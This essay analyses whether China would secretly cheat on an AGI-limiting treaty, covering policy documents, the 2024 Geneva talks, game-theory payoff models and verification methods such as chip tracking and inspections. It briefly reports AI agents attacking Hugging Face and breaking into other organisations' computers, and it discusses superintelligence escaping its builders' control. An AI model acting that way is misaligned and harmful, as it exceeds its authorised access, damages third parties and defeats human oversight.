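Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a covert AGI project. If such a project would almost never leave traces, finding none lowers that estimate only to 28%. If it would nearly always leave traces, the estimate falls to 4%. Someone who was already fairly sure that China has a covert project would still think it about as likely as not if the project had a 50% chance of being discovered and nothing was found. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree despite seeing the same lack of evidence, because they started with different estimates or because they disagree about how well China keeps secrets.

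The chance that a secret project would leave traces depends mostly on the kind of project. A site with a hundred thousand chips would need builders, suppliers, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of engineers. A 50% chance of traces after two or three years seems cautious, though a later section looks at how visible such a site would be. A few dozen researchers testing new training methods in a military institute might leave nothing for outsiders to find, and even a 10% chance could be too high. The lack of evidence is therefore moderate evidence against a huge project that has been running for years, but very weak evidence against a small or recent one.

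How much evidence turns up also depends on how thoroughly people look. Few people outside China have the language skills, technical knowledge and time to read Chinese papers and contracts as Hannas and Chang do. China made this harder in 2023 when it cut off foreign subscribers from parts of CNKI, its main database of academic papers.

The calculation assumes that no traces would appear if there were no project, but people will sometimes misread an ordinary data centre or pass on a false rumour. Suppose that a plausible report would appear 20% of the time if China had no project. If we start again from a 30% chance that China has a project and a 50% chance that a project would leave traces, one plausible report would raise the estimate to about 52%. That would justify a serious investigation, but there would still be about a 48% chance that the report was wrong.

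### What officials with access have said

Classified evidence may exist, but people who have seen it cannot describe it freely. So far, they have not mentioned a covert AGI project in public. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 threat assessment to the Senate, accompanied by the heads of the CIA, FBI, NSA and military intelligence. The written assessment described no Chinese aim in AI beyond leading the field by 2030.

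McGuire, a former National Security Council official who opposes signing an agreement now, had good reason to mention a hidden project if he could, but he based his case on other evidence. He may have known something he was not allowed to repeat, or there may have been no hidden project to know about when he left office.

The Trump administration has shown that it will publish accusations about Chinese AI, as it did over distillation. News of a secret Chinese race to AGI would also support its view that the United States must win, so its silence about such a project is slightly more informative. But the evidence on distillation came largely from American companies' own records, which the agencies could discuss without endangering a spy. A source inside a secret Chinese laboratory would be too valuable to expose to support a public accusation.

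Hints of secret evidence deserve some caution too. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" and expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The earlier estimates were badly wrong even though they came from people with access to the best secret information available.

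Governments can also withhold an accusation for years. The United States waited more than five years to publicly accuse China of a nuclear test that it says took place in June 2020. If American agencies found a hidden AI site this winter, the public might not hear of it until the 2030s.

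## Whether Beijing wants AGI enough to hide a project for it

Many China specialists doubt that Beijing has a strong motive to build AGI in secret. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A secret AGI project would be costly. It would take scarce chips away from Chinese companies, and other governments would probably punish China if they found it.
2. Leaders would accept those costs only if they thought that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage.
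3. China's leaders seem to believe neither. Their policies aim to spread AI through the economy.
4. They therefore have little reason to run such a project.

Specialists disagree most about the third step, but the second is also incomplete. A government that thinks AGI is unlikely might still pay for a small secret project as insurance. It could also break a treaty on training runs for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as wanting a better hacking model. At best, the argument shows that China is unlikely to race for AGI in secret on a large scale.

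### What Beijing's documents contain

Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, citing the 2017 national AI plan and the "AI Plus" initiative. He had examined both texts more closely two months earlier in *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026). AGI appears once in the 2017 plan, in a passing reference to mathematical models and theories, and AI Plus makes no direct reference to it. Xi Jinping also did not mention AGI when he spoke about AI at a special Politburo study session in 2025.

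The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many kinds of task. The term appeared in the official summary of a Politburo meeting in 2023, and the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, later explained it as the opposite of AI that does one specialised job. Chan concludes that the leaders did not mean AGI in the American sense. He is probably right about 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. But the article he quotes also equates the term with "strong AI", which can draw inferences as a person does, and this is close to the American sense.

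*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the harmless reading has since become harder to defend. Zilan Qian, who wrote it, studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, tells officials to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence deals separately with general-purpose models, so the drafters can hardly have meant the same thing by both terms. Both documents Chan named to the committee are older than this wording.

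Even so, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is near and will change everything. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Chan testified that the same plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all on semiconductors. That is a much stronger instruction than to "explore" AGI. The secret programme for chipmaking machines served an aim that Beijing had publicly emphasised, and we might expect similar language about AGI if it were as high a priority. However, a leadership that wanted AGI but lacked chips would also put chips first.

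The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) reads many of the same documents in the opposite way and calls AGI a "top-priority project" for the Party. Jamestown, a Washington research organisation, sees a steady progression:

- In 2018, Xi urged scientists to venture into AI's uncharted territory.
- From 2020, Beijing and then other local governments set up AGI programmes.
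- In 2025, AI Plus set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Its best point is that a government can pursue both frontier research and wide use of AI. Wide use brings growth and commercial returns, and research gives China control over the technology. American companies sell chatbots while trying to build AGI, so Beijing's enthusiasm for applications does not rule out wanting AGI too.

Jamestown's argument is weaker where it counts AI agents and large models as AGI. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 and describes the capabilities in AI Plus as "AGI-adjacent". By that standard, almost any ambitious AI policy would count as a pursuit of AGI.

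Early spending was also modest. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, the sceptic points to a ministry funding round that listed AGI alongside the metaverse. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Jamestown's evidence that China seeks AGI comes from published documents, so it is of little use in judging whether China would hide the work.

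### Would a secret race leave signs?

Carnegie's Matt Sheehan told the Los Angeles Times that Americans who expect AGI to transform the world can't believe China isn't focused on it too. They wonder, he said, whether the talk of applications is a "fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains somewhere". Chan takes this suspicion seriously and looks for actions that would give a race away:

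- **Chip imports.** A government racing to AGI would have rushed to import as many Nvidia H200 chips as possible. Beijing has weighed imports against the interests of Chinese chipmakers.
- **Control of data centres.** It might take over the data centres of Alibaba and Tencent. Chan sees no sign of this, and describes China's national computing network as a long-term effort to make better use of scattered capacity.
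- **Open models.** It would want to keep its best models to itself. Chinese companies still release theirs for anyone to download, with Beijing's encouragement.

Chan wrote this in February 2026, and the evidence since then is more mixed. *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, says central planners use the plan to reassert their authority over where computing capacity goes. But it gives a mundane reason: local governments had wasted money on data centres without checking whether anyone needed them.

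Chinese models may also be less likely to stay open than they seem. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on China's main AI conference, notes that heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, although press reports indicated that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones. Such restrictions would be as consistent with a fear of criminals using powerful hacking tools as with a race to AGI.

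The signs Chan describes would reveal a national sprint much better than they would reveal a small covert project. Beijing could gather a few thousand chips at a military site without seizing Alibaba's data centres, and continued open releases would help disguise the effort.

### Founders who name AGI as their goal

The heads of China's best-known AI companies talk about AGI much more openly than its officials do. "Our destination is AGI," DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI would be a moonshot. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, predicted that AI would pass AGI and become a superintelligence able to improve itself.

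Some of the talk about AGI in China is marketing. Zhang Peng, the head of Z.ai, spoke of AGI in an interview just before his company sold shares to the public. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose owners joke that the business is all about bubbles. Qian advises anyone who asks how seriously China takes AGI to first define "AGI" and specify whom they mean by "China".

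The founders have access to the leadership. Xi met Liang in 2025, and Premier Li Qiang met the founder of MiniMax early in 2026. ChinaTalk's sceptic warns against reading much into such meetings, because Chinese leaders meet many technology companies and gave the best seats at Xi's event to hardware makers. The companies matter more as a resource, because if Xi decided to start a covert project, he could draw on people who already know how to train strong models and want to build AGI.

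A September 2026 article in The Wire China called it a misconception that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier, citing the release of the models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2. The releases are good evidence of what the companies can do but much weaker evidence of what the Party intends, since a company would also build a strong model to sell it.

#### AI that improves AI

American laboratories expect to reach AGI largely through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research needed to build better ones. Chinese developers are trying to catch up in this field, according to the South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (2026).

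Qian gives two examples. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its own work back into its training. The institute said the system had also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as a purely commercial company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation described its work as recursive self-improvement.

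Qian doesn't think the companies were hiding anything, because automating software work is useful whatever a company believes about AGI. But the examples weaken any argument that relies on official vocabulary, including Chan's, which infers indifference partly from the absence of the term AGI, and Jamestown's, which infers ambition from its use. If Qian is right, Chinese laboratories could get quite far towards AGI without anyone in Beijing announcing it as a goal, or even thinking of it as one.

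Many Chinese scientists also think human-level intelligence requires experience of the physical world, so they want AI to control robots and learn by trial and error. This route would be much slower than automating AI research in software. It would also look like ordinary industrial policy, and inspectors who counted only chips and large training runs might miss some of it.

#### Choice or shortage?

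Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had not chosen to fall behind. He said that leaders of its top laboratories complain openly about their lack of computing power, and that Anthropic's Mythos model impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

The specialists who think Beijing is focused elsewhere partly agree with him. Chan says the shortage of chips and capital is one of the reasons for China's approach. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Qian thinks the shortage has encouraged Chinese researchers to favour theories of AGI that rely less on computing power.

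If a shortage of chips explains much of Beijing's restraint, that restraint may end when the shortage does. Chan told the committee that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but with plenty of them, China's leaders might take more interest in AGI, which American companies are trying to build.

### Ambition, fear or both?

Chinese leaders have begun to speak more openly about the dangers of AI. Sheehan (2024) wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. In July 2026, Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control". Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet, later warned of "extreme loss of control" and cited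 incidents in which American AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

In September, China released AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document which warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend". It calls for vigilance about whether this could carry AI beyond human control. The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* notes that the framework was also released in English, clearly for Western readers. This makes it somewhat weaker evidence of what leaders believe in private.

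In an essay published on 13 September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, worried most that deepfakes and influence operations could damage social stability. His second concern was cyberattacks and the theft of sensitive data. Thorbecke points out in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen wanted global cooperation on risks, but he also warned against letting one country monopolise AI, plainly meaning the United States.

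These statements show fear more clearly than ambition. Fear of losing control of AI gives a government a reason to want limits, but fear of an American monopoly gives it a reason to catch up. Chen expressed both a wish for cooperation and a fear of a monopoly in the same essay.

The statements are also weaker evidence of a belief in AGI than they seem. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while running on existing models, so an official can fear runaway AI without expecting AI to match human experts at everything.

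Fear of cyberattacks alone could lead China to cheat. Chan reports that China's security chief named recent OpenAI and Anthropic models when he warned that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. A security service that believes this will want a model at least as good, to find flaws in China's systems before adversaries do and perhaps to attack in return, but it could not legally train one under MIRI's draft treaty.

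Outside the government, some Chinese experts take extreme AI risks seriously. Scott Singer, who co-directs Carnegie's work on Chinese AI, reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for these risks, and that Anthropic's Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China that people kept raising AI safety unprompted during his eight-day visit to China in 2026, when he had about thirty conversations about AI. But his Chinese translator cautioned him that "there isn't much willingness in the Communist Party to do anything but accelerate".

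Concern about safety can even be an argument for faster development. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said Chinese developers might need to move faster until they could "also feel the risks" that worried American companies.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI formally in May 2024, when about nine from each side met for seven hours in Geneva. The Japan Times (2024) reported that month that both delegations stressed a shared wish to avoid disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer. Americans who took part have since described the meeting less favorably.

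Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said the Chinese were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and did not take the risks seriously (WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*). Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

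Jake Sullivan, who oversaw the effort as Biden's national security adviser, is less inclined to blame bad faith. He said the Chinese were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, so talk of extreme risks struck them as abstract. He also thinks Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Their suspicion is understandable, because the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for a year and a half when it sought to discuss the dangers of the systems those chips make possible.

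Ryan Hass, a China specialist at Brookings and a former White House official, puts much of the blame on poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of what it was for. Singer makes a similar point. All these accounts are American, and a Chinese participant might well say it was the Americans who avoided the main issue.

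The Geneva meeting is some evidence against the theory that Beijing wants to sign an agreement and exploit it. A government with that plan would probably have encouraged Washington to propose limits, but the Chinese delegation apparently showed little interest. Still, one badly prepared meeting can't settle the question, and Beijing may have become more strategic since.

Despite its suspicion of a trap, China has made at least one commitment on AI. In November 2024, the US and Chinese governments agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". But the promise was easy to make, because neither government had much reason to let a machine decide on nuclear war, and neither accepted inspections.

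### Why refusal is likelier than cheating

If Chinese leaders think that AGI is far off and that American limits are a trap, they would have an obvious reason to reject a strict limit. To sign and cheat, Beijing would have to admit inspectors, hide a site from them and risk punishment for a technology it doubts will arrive soon. Chan asked in September why the Chinese would accept a slowdown when they don't think a crisis is imminent, and noted that their companies are trying to speed up.

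People who know the talks well also expect no broad limit. Center thinks a "mega treaty" to slow AI is unlikely, and Singer calls a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) presents its proposal for parallel safety work as modest and pragmatic. The American strategists disagree about whether Beijing wants to sign at all, and the specialists' evidence favours McGuire's view over Dodge and Hochberg's.

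Center describes another possibility, in which Beijing promises nothing. Beijing may see American doubts about AI as an opportunity, and let the United States argue about slowing down while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. This might frustrate Washington as much as cheating would, but China would not have deceived anyone.

Whether Beijing would refuse depends on the terms, however. MIRI's draft agreement would stop Chinese companies from training the commercial models that Beijing wants in its factories and hospitals, so even a government with no interest in AGI would probably reject it. A limit far above the level of today's Chinese models would barely restrict China. Beijing might agree to it and comply without effort, at least until Chinese companies reached the limit.

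### If Chinese leaders came to believe in AGI

The specialists describe what Chinese leaders seem to think now. If those leaders became convinced that AGI was close and decisive, they would have stronger reasons both to agree to a limit and to cheat on it.

China's leaders would have a reason to sign an agreement if they expected an American company to build AGI first and thought the agreement would reliably stop it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that in a period of intense instability, China would have a strong incentive to agree if the United States slowed its own work and offered mutual inspections. But leaders who expected AGI to be built would also see much more to gain from having it, which would give them a reason to cheat.

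Coe and Vaynman's model of arms agreements shows how the two effects compete. The temptation to cheat, again leaving out δ, is λG − k: the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost. The numbers here are invented:

- **Sceptical leaders** put λ at 0.02 and G at 20, with a cost of 0.5. The temptation is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so a secret project isn't worth the money even if nobody could detect it.
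- **Convinced leaders** put λ at 0.1 and G at 100. The temptation rises to 9.5. If the chance of detection is 50% and the reward for compliance is worth 10, the expected loss from cheating is 5.5, and they cheat.
- **Convinced leaders who also fear American AGI** might value American restraint at 20 instead of 10. The expected loss doubles to 11, and they comply.

The chance of detection matters a great deal if the leaders are convinced, but hardly at all if they are sceptical. In the last example, cutting it from 50% to 30% would reduce the expected loss to 7.4, so the leaders would cheat after all.

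Another danger is that a sceptical leadership could sign a limit in good faith, thinking it was giving up little, then change its mind while the agreement was still in force. MIRI's researchers expect their halt to last perhaps for decades, which is ample time for such a change. Inspections that seemed unnecessary at the signing would then become essential, and Beijing would have a new reason to resist them.

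### How little outsiders can see

Outsiders might not notice such a change of mind. ChinaTalk suggests watching for a government that starts to concentrate resources while changing its public tone. But a government hiding a project would try to avoid doing either visibly, and it could leave AI Plus as it is.

Qian has traced one way ideas about AGI reach China's leaders. In April 2025, a professor named Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. By Zheng's definition, AGI must sense its surroundings, including people, and adjust its behaviour to them, as well as process data. Eleven months later, the Five-Year Plan contained ideas and phrases that Chinese scientists had been using to discuss AGI. The briefing shows that Xi has heard from someone who takes AGI seriously, but not what he concluded, because the Politburo publishes only official summaries of its sessions.

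In May 2026, Sullivan said he thought the Chinese still weren't as convinced about AGI as the Americans. He is better placed than most to judge, since he had access to American intelligence for four years. But he left office in January 2025, just as DeepSeek-R1 was giving China new confidence and more than a year before AGI appeared in the Five-Year Plan.

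## Whether a hidden project would pay, and whether it would be detected

One argument for expecting China to cheat applies to any government, including the American one, whatever its political system or record. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other country, the first government to build it would gain more than any treaty could offer. Every government would then be tempted to sign an agreement limiting development, keep a secret project going and try to finish first.

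### The same temptation in Washington

The belief behind this argument is easier to find in American statements than in Chinese ones. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that countries with superintelligence will "wield complete dominance" over countries without it, and Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Hindustan Times reported. A Chinese strategist could cite these remarks to argue that Washington would cheat, and they would support that argument better than the quotations Dodge and Hochberg have about Beijing support theirs.

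The United States would also have more chips to hide. China has about a seventh of America's compute, by one estimate. If each country hid 1% of its chips, the secret American project would have seven times as much compute as the Chinese one.

Several democracies have hidden weapons work for years, which weakens any American claim that the country's courts and press would expose such a project. A better reason to doubt that the project would stay secret, from Katzke and Futerman, is that China could watch its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. American agencies could watch for the same signs in China.

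The Chinese fears on record are of an unfair deal, not of a secret American laboratory. According to Hindustan Times, state media denounced Amodei's slowdown proposal as a ploy to delay Chinese AI, and Beijing is wary of accepting rules that would not apply to American companies. It also wants an equal say in what counts as a threat. But a Chinese government that believed the argument from incentives would have to fear a secret American laboratory too, and Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips.

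The argument gives each government a reason to demand inspections, but no reason to think the other is unusually dishonest.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if they had kept their word. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers restraint as long as the other side restrains itself, and builds only if it expects the other side to build.

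The table shows the payoff to one government. The first two rows use Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, and the third changes one of those numbers to produce a prisoner's dilemma.

| What this government does | Other side keeps the agreement | Other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the agreement | 10 | 0 |
| Builds, in a trust dilemma | 2 | 1 |
| Builds, in a prisoner's dilemma | 15 | 1 |

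In both models, this government should build if the other side builds, because its payoff is then 1 if it builds and 0 if it doesn't. The models differ only in the payoff from building alone, which is 15 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the trust dilemma. Mutual restraint gives 10 in both, so building alone is better than mutual restraint only in the prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman give three reasons why building superintelligence alone might be worth little. The builder could lose control of the system. A rival that saw the project as a threat to its survival could attack before it was finished. The few people in charge of the system could also seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman apply the last reason to American democracy, but it should also worry the Chinese Communist Party, which guards its power closely.

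Their first reason starts from a premise of the case for racing, that an AGI system could overwhelm the armed forces of every great power. Such a system would be just as dangerous to its builder if it escaped control. They also think it could give a decisive lead only if it improved extremely fast, which would leave the builder very little time to learn how to control it.

Suppose that dominance is worth 20 to a government that keeps control of its system and nothing to one that loses control. If the risk of losing control is 25%, building alone is worth 15, as in the table's prisoner's dilemma. If the risk is 90%, building alone is worth 2, as in the trust dilemma. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma when the risk passes 50%.

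Katzke and Futerman write that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster would be enough to make both governments prefer restraint. That seems too strong, since in this example a government facing a 25% risk still wants to build. Their conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that governments want security above all and care much less about dominating others. If dominance were worth only 11, a 10% risk would be enough to make a government prefer restraint.

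Leaders face a prisoner's dilemma if they expect superintelligence to be both decisive and controllable, and a trust dilemma if they think it would probably escape control or start a war. Leaders who think it is far off don't see a large prize. Many China specialists believe that Xi and his colleagues hold this last view.

#### How much trust is enough

Governments in a trust dilemma can still end up racing. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so building looks safer and it builds. Inspections that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would reverse that decision, even if American leaders were no more trusting by temperament.

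The payoff table also shows how confident a government needs to be that the other side will comply. If *p* is the probability that the other side keeps the agreement, restraint is worth 10*p* and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. These payoffs favour cooperation so strongly that the United States should comply even if it thinks China will probably cheat. If building alone were worth 8 instead of 2, the required probability would rise to 33%. In the prisoner's dilemma, no level of trust is enough, and only the threat of a penalty can make a government comply.

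Even leaders who are terrified of superintelligence might be tempted to cheat on a treaty by building something less powerful. A model somewhat above the treaty's limit could be excellent at hacking and carry little risk of escaping control. The MIRI draft sets its limit so low that a government could go far beyond it before building anything that frightened its leaders.

### When cheating pays

A government that is tempted to cheat has to ask whether it would get away with it. Leaving aside the cost of the work, cheating pays if

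(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

Here *d* is the chance of detection, *G* is what the government expects to gain if nobody detects the project, and *L* is what it would lose if somebody did. This model is similar to Coe and Vaynman's but simpler.

Suppose *G* is 30 and *L* is 70. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected gain is 24 and the expected loss is 14, so the government cheats. If the chance is 40%, the gain falls to 18 and the loss rises to 28, so it complies. The break-even point is *G*/(*G* + *L*), which is 30% here. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being certain to catch it, but the chance of detection they need rises with the government's potential gain.

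A project can stay hidden and still fail, so *G* has to account for the chance of failure. If winning the race is worth 300 and a hidden project has a 10% chance of winning it, *G* is 30.

The loss, *L*, depends on what other governments would do. They could resume their own AI work, impose sanctions or attack the site. Fear of war might be "enforcement enough", as Katzke and Futerman suggest, but the United States responded slowly to China's missile sales to Pakistan even though it had evidence early. If Beijing expected a similar response to a hidden data centre, *L* would be small and even good inspectors would do little to deter cheating.

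### Would a larger American lead make China comply?

McGuire expects China to comply if the American lead grows to as much as two years. He expects that a hidden project would then be less likely to catch up, and that American agencies, with better AI, would be more likely to find it.

Both changes would help. With a prize worth 300, a 10% chance of success, a loss of 70 and a 20% chance of detection, China cheats. If the larger lead cuts the chance of success to 3%, *G* falls to 9. If the chance of detection also doubles to 40%, the expected gain is 5.4 and the expected loss is 28, so China complies by a wide margin.

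But McGuire's policy would probably reduce the loss as well. His "maximum pressure" campaign would close every loophole in the chip controls before any agreement, and Washington can't threaten to take away chips that China no longer gets. If *L* fell from 70 to 10, the expected loss would be only 4, and China would cheat despite the larger lead. Washington could give China something to lose by relaxing some controls in exchange for a signature, but some of the extra chips could go to a hidden site.

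The American lead might not last under an agreement either, because an effective limit would stop the leading American companies while a hidden Chinese project kept advancing, if slowly. If that project were small, a two-year lead could protect the United States for much longer than two years, but not indefinitely. The Chinese government might also feel threatened by American AI, which would give it more reason to want an equally powerful system of its own.

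So McGuire is probably right that a larger lead would make a hidden project less likely to succeed. Whether it would make China comply depends on what China would still have to lose by cheating, and his plan relies mainly on the threat of American reprisal.

### How large a hidden project would be

McGuire also calls any agreement "impossible to verify", which can't be judged without some idea of what inspectors would be looking for. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s is a useful example:

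- **Electricity.** An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts (MW). Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that to 140 MW, about as much as 115,000 American homes use on average.
- **Training.** If the chips did useful work at 40% of their peak speed for 90 days, the site would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is 300 times the ceiling in the MIRI draft and about 75 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) and about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 (xAI, 2025). The hidden site could repeat GPT-4's training in about six days and Grok 4's in about five months. The largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger, though companies rarely publish the figures.

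A serious attempt at AGI would take more than a single training run. Researchers would also need compute to test ideas, and to run AI systems if those did much of the research. This work could easily take more compute than the final training run. A project with 100,000 H100s would probably have trouble overtaking today's leading companies if they kept going, but it would have a much better chance if everyone else had stopped.

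### How much compute China has

Inspectors could more easily notice 100,000 missing chips if they knew how many China had. Published figures differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

Hindustan Times puts China's available computing power at one-seventh of America's but doesn't name its source. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Both figures could be right, because McGuire is counting one year's production, while China's total stock also includes foreign chips that its companies bought before the controls tightened, bought legally since, or smuggled in. Some estimates may also include chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

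Strider, a company that sells intelligence about foreign competitors, gives a third figure in *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge*, which reports that China was racing to have 105 EFLOPS of AI computing power by 2025. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the reduced precision usual in AI training, but only about 7 × 10¹³ at standard 32-bit precision. The target is therefore equal to about 100,000 H100s if it counts reduced-precision operations, or about 1.5 million if it counts 32-bit ones. China may also have missed the target, and new data centres may be half empty.

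Estimates of Chinese compute are also uncertain because it isn't always clear who owns the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million in total, or enough to buy about 430 H100s at roughly $31,000 each. But one Singapore company, Megaspeed, imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy almost 150,000 H100s, and C4ADS says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Whether an estimate counts Megaspeed's hardware as Chinese could therefore change the total by more than the entire compute of our hidden site.

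Counting might still work, since under an agreement inspectors could enter the data centres and examine purchase records. But they could not check China's declaration against a reliable outside total, because nobody has published one.

### What outsiders and inspectors could find

#### Satellites and other national technical means

Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be "incredibly difficult to reliably keep secret". With present methods it would need a huge data centre, and other countries could easily observe the construction with satellites and other remote surveillance. Since rivals can already see such buildings, this monitoring would not expose any new military secrets.

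Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are much less confident. They think hidden data centres may be difficult to detect and recommend tracking the chips instead. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a model across several sites, so a project that today needs one enormous building might later use many smaller ones. They warn that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that training across several sites would make control harder.

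Scher and Thiergart seem right to be cautious about satellite detection. Satellite images can show a large building with heavy cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside or what they are computing. China also has many legitimate data centres. Satellites are most useful when a treaty requires every large data centre to be declared, because then any undeclared one is suspicious.

#### Tracking chips

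Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track each new chip from the factory to its destination. Governments would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart say countries could begin such inspections immediately if they allowed access.

Later chips could report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly where it was. Each chip would use a secret digital key to prove its identity, so the system would fail if someone extracted the key and used it elsewhere. To prevent this, chipmakers would have to make chips much harder to tamper with.

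#### Checking what declared chips do

A government could also cheat in a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to prevent this. The operator logs everything the chips do, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. If the log is accurate, it shows how many chip-hours are unexplained, and the operator must show that these are too few for a forbidden training run.

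The accuracy inspectors need depends greatly on where the treaty sets its limit. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, or 3% of that total, so inspectors enforcing MIRI's ceiling would have to account for about 97% of the data centre's work. Our run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times the data centre's 90-day total. A lower ceiling therefore makes honest compliance harder to prove, though it gives more protection against future risks.

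Another method limits how much data can move between groups of chips. A small group of chips could still answer users' questions, since text contains little data, but the groups could not exchange the much larger amounts needed to train a big model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this promising because it would need only minor changes to existing technology.

They still think it is difficult to rule out large training runs by a determined state, and most of the tools they describe need years of development. One type of secure add-on device might take less than two years to design and test. In the meantime, a government could make up for weak technology by giving inspectors more access, but the obstacle to this is more political than technical, particularly for a country that worries about what inspectors might learn.

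In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) similarly finds workable ways to verify some AI agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices used in sensitive fields, such as weapons. A limit on large training runs would avoid most of that resistance, because inspectors would not need to examine drones or missiles.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

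People may reveal what satellites and cameras miss. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests offering informants large rewards, citing a US programme for reporting financial crime that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests guaranteeing asylum to their families, though getting a family out of China would be a separate problem.

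Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, with someone from the interviewee's own country overseeing. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people in the world have skills relevant to frontier AI. That is few enough for an agency to notice if a group of prominent researchers stopped publishing and changed jobs.

### Where the studies admit gaps

The findings of Scher's 2026 study of 28 ways to check a ban on AI research are the best support for McGuire's pessimism. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so he has good reason to want verification to work.

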